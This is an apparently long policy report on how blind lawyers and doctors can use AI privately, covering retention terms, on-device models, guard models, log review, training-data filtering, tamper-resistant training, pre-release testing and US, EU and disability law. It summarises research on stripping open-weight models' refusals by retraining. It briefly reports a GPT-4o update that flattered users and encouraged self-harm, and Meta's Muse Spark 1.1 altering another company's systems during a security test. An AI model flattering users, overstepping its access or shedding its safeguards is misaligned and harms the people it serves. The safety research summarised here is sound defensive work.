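Learning to set up the storage, encryption keys and access logs would take her much longer than it would take a bank's security department. Someone also has to review the alerts. Help Net Security tells security managers at regulated firms that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". Because she works alone, she would be reviewing alerts about her own account. That would still help her notice a stolen access key, but it would not be a check on her own misuse.

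More than 100 organisations helped Anthropic design EFS, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security describes their input as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. Law was among the industries represented, but a system designed around banks' security teams was unlikely to suit someone working alone.

Her best chance of getting these protections is probably through another company. Anthropic allows the makers of certain products built on Claude to extend ZDR on its Fable models to their own eligible business customers. A company that makes software for small law firms could negotiate terms once for thousands of them and employ people to review the alerts. The lawyer would have to check that company's terms too, because it might keep its own copy of her files. She could also rent an open-weight model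 from a host that offers ZDR or confidential computing, and many hosts will sell to anyone with a credit card.

If a small clinic can get a business associate agreement that covers OpenAI's API, it can send patient information even under Private Retention or Safety Retention, once OpenAI has set up its account for one of them. HIPAA therefore doesn't require the clinic to obtain ZDR. The agreement doesn't cover live web searches, so a doctor who asks the model to look up a patient's rare condition online could send identifying details outside its protection.

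### Apps for blind users

ZDR and PSP protect OpenAI's customers, and when a blind person uses an assistive app, the customer is the company that makes the app. If Be My Eyes used PSP for its image describer, for example, Be My Eyes, as the customer, would control the storage and receive the full alerts. The person who photographed the letter would have neither the key nor the alert, and would depend on the app's privacy policy.

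The app maker also has a reason to keep records. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' behaviour, and a maker that deletes everything can't easily tell which user caused an alert. OpenAI's privacy promise could therefore lead the app maker to log more.

Anthropic limits temporary zero data retention on its Fable models to customers' internal business applications, so a public app for blind people wouldn't qualify. The arrangement for products built on Claude covers business customers. It might help a blind lawyer whose firm buys the app, but not someone who downloads it at home.

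Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and OpenAI designed PSP for eligible business and API customers. Using ChatGPT directly, which is the cheapest way to get a page described by a leading model, is therefore one of the least confidential options.

Apple's and Google's services are easier to access. Anyone with a supported phone gets the same protected hardware as everyone else, without having to apply or contact a sales team. Users can't choose the model, though, and an assistive app from another company doesn't become confidential just because it runs on the same phone.

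### Without a connection

Every service in this section needs an internet connection. A lawyer may have no signal in a courthouse basement, and a prison may prohibit her from bringing in a connected device. A doctor may have no signal on a home visit in a remote area, and a clinic can lose its connection in a storm when it most needs its records.

Without a connection, a phone that relies on Private Cloud Compute can still do simpler tasks on the device, but it can't send out harder ones, which are likely to include reading a dense contract. A blind lawyer who can't wait for a connection before her meeting needs a model that is already on her machine.

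## Which safeguards still work on the user's own device?

Safeguards on a private machine can help people who make honest mistakes and restrain employees who break the rules, but few work against the machine's owner. A lawyer who might act on a misread contract wants the check to work. A paralegal who asks the firm's model about a neighbour's divorce file might tamper with the check, so it has to run on a machine he can't change. An owner who wants help with an attack controls the machine and so can switch off any check that runs beside an open-weight model.

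| Measure | Honest user who errs | Employee who breaks the rules | Owner determined to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that admit doubt | Help if the model recognises its doubt | No effect | No effect |
| Guard model | Catches some accidents | Works on a server the employee can't alter | No effect |
| Logs that someone else reviews | Can reveal repeated faults | Catch some misuse afterwards | No effect |
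| Removing dangerous material from training data | Little effect | Limits what the model can tell them | Causes some delay, but how much is disputed |
| Training that resists tampering | Can fade if the organisation retrains the model | Refusals still apply | Usually a short delay |
| Testing a worsened copy before release | Little effect | Little effect | Can stop a release, but does nothing afterwards |
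| Closed model built into a phone | The maker can correct faults | Hard to alter | Hard to alter, but easy to replace with an open-weight model |

### Admitting doubt to someone who can't check

A blind lawyer can't glance at the page to see whether the model misread it, so the answer itself has to tell her how far to trust it. Li and Yao tried to build this into OpenGlass, the camera glasses and laptop described earlier, by writing separate instructions for each task:

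- When warning about obstacles, the model suggests what to do. If it is unsure, it asks the user to hold still and take another picture, and it must never say the way is clear without evidence.
- When looking for an object, it gives a direction, or says it isn't sure and suggests moving the camera around.
- When reading a sign, it quotes the text before explaining it, or says the sign is unreadable.
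- When judging the picture itself, it says whether the image is dim or blurred and suggests more light, moving closer or holding the camera steady.

These instructions worked for some tasks. The model assessed picture quality correctly all 30 times. It declined to answer 14 of the 30 obstacle questions and made no confident mistakes on the rest. But it never reported that a sign was unreadable, even when it misread one. Excluding the picture-quality task, the model gave 45 answers, and 13 (29%) were confident mistakes. Li and Yao's overall rate is lower, at 10.8%, because it also counts the picture-quality questions and the questions the model declined to answer.

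Li and Yao also ran the system without its safety rules, and the average score stayed at 1.33 out of 2. An average can hide changes in individual tasks, but this suggests that telling a model to express uncertainty isn't enough unless it can also detect when it can't read something.

For QR codes, Li and Yao suggest using an ordinary decoding program instead. A QR code contains extra data for detecting errors, so the decoder almost always either reads it correctly or reports an error. The lawyer can use similar checks on a contract. International bank account numbers contain check digits, so a short program can catch most misread ones. The lawyer can also check that the instalments in a payment schedule add up to the stated total.

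Quoting helps for a similar reason. If the model's answer is only that the tenant has two months to leave, she has no wording to compare. If the answer first quotes the clause, she can search for those words in the output of her text-recognition software. The quotation can still be made up, but then it probably won't appear in that output.

A second photograph helps when the first was blurred or cut off the edge of the page, but not when the fax itself is faded or the model often misreads a particular word. If someone else made the scan, the lawyer can ask for a better one, or for the original file, which her screen reader may be able to read without any AI.

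The lawyer can also give the page to two models and check the places where they disagree. Suppose each misreads 2 figures in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread the same figure only 4 times in 10,000. But the same smudge can cause both models to make the same mistake, and if half of one model's mistakes also appear in the other's output, 1 figure in 100 will be wrong with no disagreement for her to notice. Two models built from the same base model are especially likely to share mistakes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a few base models underlie many applications, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. She should therefore choose models from different developers.

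### Guard models

Guard models can run on the same machine as the main model. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma look for categories of harm such as violence, harassment and sexual content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy its user has written and reasons about whether a text breaks it. A law firm, for example, could write a policy against using the main model for private business without training anything. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by retraining gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and that accessible retraining lets other defenders build their own guard models.

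At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest Llama Guard 3 needs about half a gigabyte of memory for its weights, the 8-billion-parameter version needs 4 gigabytes, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs more than 10. A laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory that is already running Qwen3.8 27B might have room for the smallest. The others would fit better on an office server.

Small guard models also raise more false alarms. In Meta's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless English answers and the 1-billion-parameter version about 9%. A lawyer who has the model read 200 harmless pages a day could expect about 8 false alarms from the larger guard and 18 from the smaller one. On her own laptop, she could set the guard to warn her instead of blocking the answer, so a false alarm wouldn't stop her from reading a client's file.

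These guards screen for harmful content, so they won't catch a change from "30 days" to "60 days". IBM's Granite Guardian can also check whether an answer is supported by a text supplied with it, but that doesn't help if the main model misread the text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists Granite Guardian among several guards that developers have released alongside their main models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is another, and a natural match for the lawyer's Qwen model.

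Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, accept that anyone with the weights can bypass a guard. They still recommend releasing one because it helps prevent accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated users. A guard is much stronger when an organisation runs both it and the model on its own server, because a user such as a paralegal can then send requests only through the guard and has no access to its settings.

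### Logs that someone else reads

A firm or hospital can also record what its staff ask and have someone review the records. A reviewer can catch misuse that looks harmless to a guard model. For example, a patient's doctor can properly ask about her test results, but if her ex-husband works in the same hospital and asks the same question, he breaches confidentiality. The guard model receives the same text in both cases, but a reviewer can check who was treating her.

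OpenGlass shows what a useful record contains. For each test question, Li and Yao kept the task, the instructions, the correct answer and the model's exact response, so that others could trace a failure to its cause. Outside a test nobody has the correct answer, so a reviewer would need the original image to tell whether the model misread it. But Li and Yao advise keeping as few raw images as possible. A law firm can avoid storing a second copy by recording the number the document already has in the firm's filing system.

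The log should be kept on a server where ordinary staff can't edit it, and the reviewer must be someone who is allowed to see the file. Finding such a reviewer is harder in a law firm than in most companies, because a firm may have to keep one team's documents from another. A single reviewer for the whole office could see documents from both teams and break that separation.

Reading everything is rarely practical, but a sample can catch repeated misuse:

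chance of catching someone = 1 − (1 − share of requests reviewed)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of improper requests. If a reviewer reads 5% of requests at random and recognises misuse on sight, an employee who makes one improper request has a 5% chance of being caught, and one who makes 20 has a 64% chance. In a firm where 500 lawyers each make 20 requests a day, the reviewer would have to read 500 requests daily, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each. A guard model could shorten this by ranking requests for review.

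The rules on monitoring employees may limit such reviews. Under its works council's conditions, the hospital in Bonn could presumably look into a reported incident, but searching for employees who misuse the model would be harder. Staff can also avoid a log by photographing a file and using a model on their own phone. A firm can control which programs run on its computers but has much less control over employees' own devices.

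### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If an owner is determined to do harm and nobody else can see the machine, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights before publishing them. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted some of the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested for this knowledge with questions about related but harmless facts.

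The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two entries from a list of specialised terms. In the stricter version of the filter, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and restored many of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

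The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder version of the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models. This matters to a hospital that wants to retrain a model on its own notes without weakening its safeguards.

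The experiment doesn't show what a well-funded group could do, because its longest attack took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour each. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it with the question. One of the added safeguards prevented this, but no model withstood both supplied information and retraining.

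Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works for whole areas of science but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering may be hard to use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing only some of the data on a subject may also achieve little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

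Two papers from 2026 make it less clear how well filtering a model's training data protects it against retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and found that retraining could reverse the filtering with relatively few resources. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* re-examined the Deep Ignorance models and rewrote some of the unfiltered model's parameters in an equivalent form that left its answers unchanged. That model then relearned more slowly than the filtered one. Some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights are arranged rather than from the missing knowledge, although this finding covers only the runs and the amount of retraining tested.

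Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text, and after every 50 training steps they added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model then had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

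For a model with about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone required 100,000 tokens and the combined method 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in a model a ninth of the size, so it may be greater in larger models. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about fifteen novels, which isn't much text to collect. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well models answered questions.

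The combined method also made the model worse at biology. A developer who removed a dangerous subject from a real model would have to keep what a doctor needs to know about infections or poisons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The resulting models were also easier to train to refuse dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones.

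### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers can also teach a model dangerous material and then try to make its refusals hard to remove. Some methods are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour if someone retrains it. Others are meant to make such retraining destroy the model's general abilities, so that it stops refusing but is no longer competent.

Developers of these defences often report that they resist thousands of training steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further* why this is likely to continue. The developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the published model and train it for longer.

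In tests of six defences on four open-weight models at three training speeds, all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one at the start. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models were almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one by the end. But one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some of the other models became harmful only by losing general ability.

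Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TamperBench*, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. For every model, at least one kind raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

These defences still slow tampering, and an employee who can use the firm's model but can't retrain it will get the same refusals as before. But someone who wants a model without refusals may not have to retrain anything. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for others to download.

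### Testing the worst version before release

Since a model can lose its refusals, a developer can assess how dangerous it would be without them before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues made a copy that hardly ever refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

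The retrained copy was less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. In OpenAI's four biology tests, the copy beat o3 only once, by one point. It did about as well as o3 in tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained copy didn't reach "High" in either subject, and OpenAI then released the original model.

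Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open-weight models the same dangerous training, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. A bigger concern is that every developer can argue that its model adds little to what is already available. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

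Few developers had reported testing deliberately worsened copies of their models by late 2025. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of that year's most popular open-weight language models. Documentation for six mentioned removing unsafe training data, but none mentioned training to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a deliberately worsened copy. The other developers may have done more than they disclosed.

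Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested its Inkling models in a similar way before releasing them in 2026. It made versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered. It also had outside testers examine how Inkling responded to people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. Such testing can protect honest users because they will keep the safeguards in place.

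A developer can also give defenders access first. Tse and colleagues describe how selected security companies evaluated GLM-5.3 in August 2026 before Z.AI published the weights. This gives defenders some time to prepare, but it didn't keep a dangerous ability out of the published model. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

### Closed models built into phones

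The maker of a closed on-device model, such as Google's Gemini Nano, controls the model's safeguards. Apple has a similar model on recent iPhones. Apple lets other companies' apps use the model and applies its own checks to the inputs and outputs.

A phone maker can correct a fault by sending every phone an update, without seeing what anyone has asked. Companies that host closed models can do the same. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with an earlier version after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A phone maker has more control than the developer of an open-weight model but less than a company that hosts its own, because a phone that stays offline,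 or whose owner ignores updates, will keep the old version.

Employers benefit from a closed model because staff can't easily retrain it or remove its checks. When a closed model is stored on a phone, the phone's owner can't easily do so either, although a skilled attacker might eventually extract the weights. Developers could make this harder by locking a model to particular secure hardware, but Casper and colleagues expect that to be useful only in niche cases.

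The phone maker still can't spot a pattern of misuse or close an account if the requests never leave the phone. Someone who finds a way around the checks can keep using it until an update blocks it. The danger is limited mainly because models that fit on phones are much weaker than the best ones. An owner can download a more capable open-weight model without these checks to a laptop, so the phone maker's safeguards restrict its own model more than they restrict the owner.

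## What laws and proposals apply to open weights and private assistive AI?

US federal law allows a blind lawyer to download an open-weight model but does not clearly entitle her to use one at work. Lawmakers have treated the release of weights as a security and competition issue and disabled people's access to work as a discrimination issue, and the rules on one rarely mention the other.

### The 2024 decision to wait for evidence

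In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. NTIA received 332 written comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised against restricting the models then available.

Instead, NTIA wanted the government to study models and their uses, track indicators of each risk, and set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy. If the evidence later justified it, officials could restrict access to models. They could also take other measures, such as making the materials for a biological weapon harder to obtain.

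NTIA admitted in its report that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024), and it didn't conclude that open weights were safe. Models have changed a great deal since then. The Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 are the sort of evidence NTIA wanted the government to look for.

Later policy continued to favour open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an export rule from Biden's last week in office that covered some closed models' weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 and encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan that July.

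### What Washington has done since

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government decides which models qualify by assessing their hacking ability through a classified process. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing for publishing a model, and it doesn't mention open weights.

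The framework that followed in August covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders (Fortune, 2026). It may not last, because officials told AI companies that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House still hadn't published the framework in September.

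The government has much more power over a model that a company hosts than over one that people run on their own computers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A lawyer who relied on Fable to read documents would have lost it without warning, but nobody could have switched off an open-weight model running on her laptop.

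### Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including the Qwen model the lawyer uses, so restrictions on Chinese models could affect her even if open weights in general stay legal.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several measures that officials have considered. One would make US companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Another would put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires licences for dealings with listed companies. The list mainly controls what others may supply to a company, so it does little to stop downloads. Americans can still download GLM even though its developer, Zhipu, is already on the list.

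A rule on hosts could be counterproductive. It would discourage American cloud companies from offering Qwen, even though they can at least look for misuse, while people who already had the weights could keep using them privately.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, a December 2025 defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

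*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would widen the purchasing rules. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but the newsletter mentions none for accessibility. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies, including Alibaba, or models derived from those.

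The Senate bill counts quantisation as a way of deriving one model from another, so a compressed copy of Qwen would still be banned. A blind lawyer at the Pentagon would have to switch to a model such as Google's Gemma 4. A lawyer in private practice could keep using Qwen, unless a government client passed the restriction on to her firm.

In November two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls for an American alternative and for better information about which models are in use. That information will be hard to get, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. According to the report, stripping a Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. The investigators also asked whether Americans must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House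 Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). A sole practitioner who needs a good free model has the same problem.

China could also restrict the supply of open weights. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on Chinese companies' most advanced weights. The lawyer would keep her copy of Qwen but might not get the next version and its corrections.

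### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is exempt from the first two obligations if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can't claim the exemption if it requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Sharma notes that Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate such an agreement for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is therefore open-weight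 but probably doesn't qualify as open-source for this exemption.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can designate others and a developer can contest the presumption. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if they publish the weights.

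Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering a developer to withdraw a model, and fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even if a withdrawal order removed a model from download sites, copies would remain on people's laptops. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

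A law firm that merely downloads Qwen doesn't take on the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, a firm that retrains a model generally becomes its developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which no law office is likely to do. Other rules can still apply depending on how the firm uses the model. The Act's open-source exemption for finished AI systems doesn't cover high-risk uses, such as some medical devices and tools that help judges interpret the law.

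### California and New York

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a growing number of state laws on the most advanced models and a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and makes no exception for open weights. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

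A standard estimate shows which models these limits are likely to reach:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens to reach the EU's limit | Training tokens to reach the states' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 617 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

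Alibaba trained Qwen3, an earlier generation, on about 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba and Moonshot used similar amounts for the models in the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be over the European limit, Qwen3.8 27B would be under it, and neither would reach the American one. The formula leaves out some later stages of training, so the true compute totals are higher.

Another Californian law applies to websites where people download open weights. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a generative model that doesn't put the required hidden labels in the images, video or audio it makes. The lawyer's model produces only text, so this shouldn't affect her.

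### What disability law promises

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for disabled employees, unless this would cause undue hardship. The statute's examples include special equipment and qualified readers. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces this part of the Act, listed screen-reading software and text recognition among the possible accommodations for people with visual disabilities. But an employer can choose among accommodations that work. If a colleague can read a contract aloud promptly and accurately, a law firm could offer that instead of a local model.

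Blind welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania had been paying people to read their clients' paperwork to them, at a time when no machine could do the job. In *Nelson v. Thornburgh* (1983), a federal court ordered the state to provide readers.

The ADA's rules on "effective communication" come closer to requiring private access. Under Justice Department regulations, public bodies and many businesses, including law offices and hospitals, must provide aids in a way that will "protect the privacy and independence of the individual with a disability". These rules mainly benefit members of the public, such as customers and patients. They would help a blind client who needs to read her lawyer's letter, but a blind lawyer employed by the firm has to rely on the employment rules, which lack this wording.

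Courts have sometimes treated help from another person as inadequate. Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, asked to take the bar exam on a computer with a screen reader and magnifier. The examiners offered other aids, including a human reader, but in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld orders requiring them to provide the software. In *National Federation of the Blind v. Lamone* (2016), another appeals court required Maryland to provide an online tool that let blind people mark absentee ballots privately. Neither case settles what a law firm must do, because the exam rules are stricter than the employment rules and voting has its own tradition of secrecy.

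### If an employer bans AI

The courts and the EEOC do not appear to have said, in published decisions or guidance, whether an employer that bans AI tools must offer a blind employee a private alternative. The EEOC issued guidance on AI and disability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but that guidance covered software that assesses workers and job applicants.

Under the general rules, an employer probably can't refuse an accommodation request just because the ban applies to everyone. In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an accommodation may require an exception to a neutral rule. The employer must consider what would work for this employee, but it doesn't have to choose AI. Ordinary text recognition might be enough for typed contracts, and a human assistant might read the rest.

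The lawyer's case is strongest if those options fail. Suppose she receives scanned exhibits at nine in the evening for a hearing the next morning, the text-recognition software can't read them, and the firm's assistant has gone home. She could ask to use an approved model on a firm laptop with no internet connection. The firm couldn't then object that the documents would go to an AI company, but it could still object that small models misread figures, so she would need to explain how she would check the model's readings. If the firm was worried about Chinese software, it could offer another model.

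This argument doesn't help people without an employer, such as sole practitioners. It also doesn't help a firm's owners if they don't count as its employees. The ADA doesn't cover the smallest employers, though some state laws do.

### Europe and the UN convention

A directive from 2000 requires EU countries to make employers provide reasonable accommodation, but it doesn't mention AI. The European Accessibility Act, in force for new products since June 2025, covers consumer computers, phones, e-readers and services such as online shopping and banking. It requires these products to protect users' privacy when they use accessibility features. It doesn't require features such as image description to run on the device, so a cloud version with good privacy terms might comply. The Act also doesn't require employers to buy anything for their staff. The AI Act adds accessibility requirements for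 high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

The broader UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries that join to promote affordable assistive technology, protect disabled people's personal and health information as well as they protect everyone else's, and ensure reasonable accommodation at work. They must also consult disabled people when making policies that affect them. The EU has joined, but the United States, which signed in 2009, has never ratified it. The convention's privacy article protects the lawyer's own information rather than her client's, so she would have to combine it with the article on work to argue for a confidential reading tool.

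### A proposal to test open models before release

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University makes the most detailed proposal in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He wants Congress to require safety testing of open and closed models before release. Developers would have to reduce the risks they found, and the government would ban any model that failed. It would enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. MacCarthy also wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons.

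The benefit would be a chance to stop a dangerous model before anyone could copy it. MacCarthy points to Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason to test it less carefully.

The main objection is that people can remove the safeguards after the test. MacCarthy himself cites an experiment by Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, in which a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed answered questions about how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by retraining them or using their answers to train another model. His reply understates the difference, because a company that hosts a model can close a user's account or refuse to retrain the model. A better reply is that testers could examine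 a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model on that.

He also argues that bans can be useful even if criminals ignore them. He notes that governments ban guns and child abuse images, and says that banning a model makes it harder to get. A ban would probably stop most companies and casual users, but it would be less effective against a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy.

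NTIA's thresholds are a milder version of the same idea, since restrictions would tighten only as evidence of danger grew. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Their *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for technical safeguards, new standards and preparing society for misuse.

The blind lawyer could accept any of these proposals if the tests applied only to the most capable models. A small model that reads contracts would probably pass, but if every release needed an expensive review, a charity that adapted a model for blind users might not be able to afford the review.

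### Ideas that nobody has proposed for disabled professionals

Other measures could give disabled professionals more private tools. Each has a precedent, but no organisation appears to have proposed any of them for this purpose.

| Idea | How it could work | Benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to stronger models | A provider checks a lawyer's or doctor's credentials and relaxes its filters on subjects such as injuries and drugs | A capable model with fewer false alarms | She has to identify herself and still send the file to a provider |
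| Public funding for small open assistive models | Grants pay for models that read documents on cheap computers | A free offline tool for people without an employer | A general model may overtake it |
| Zero-retention terms for small practices | A bar association signs one contract for all its members | Terms that only large firms can usually negotiate | Criminals might pose as small firms to avoid monitoring |
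| Approved secure toolkits | A regulator or hospital tests a model with its settings and checks, then publishes the list | An employer has a reason to trust the tool | The list goes out of date, and employers may refuse anything else |

Vetted access already exists for cybersecurity. The June executive order lets the government help choose trusted partners for early access to powerful models, and directs officials to help rural hospitals and others get cybersecurity tools, possibly including such models. This is meant to protect the hospitals' computers, not to give doctors or lawyers a less restricted model. Vetting also works only for hosted models. According to a Just Security article on export controls, applying identity checks to downloads would mean "destroying the core of open access".

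The nearest precedent for public funding is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme meant to give researchers outside big companies computing power and data. Since Choudhary and colleagues' specially trained model did worse than a larger general one at reading text, grants might do more good if they paid blind people to test existing models and developers to make the software that runs those models work with screen readers.

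A group contract is the easiest of the four to arrange, because it needs no new law and Anthropic already allows something similar for developers who build products on Claude. A bar association could also confirm that each member was a real lawyer, which would partly answer the objection about criminals.

Approved toolkits would help most where an employer bans AI, because the employee could ask for a specific setup instead of arguing about AI in general. In Britain, the government's Access to Work scheme pays for equipment that disabled people, including the self-employed, need for work. It could in principle pay for a suitable laptop, but somebody would still have to keep testing the models.

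### Who spoke for disabled users

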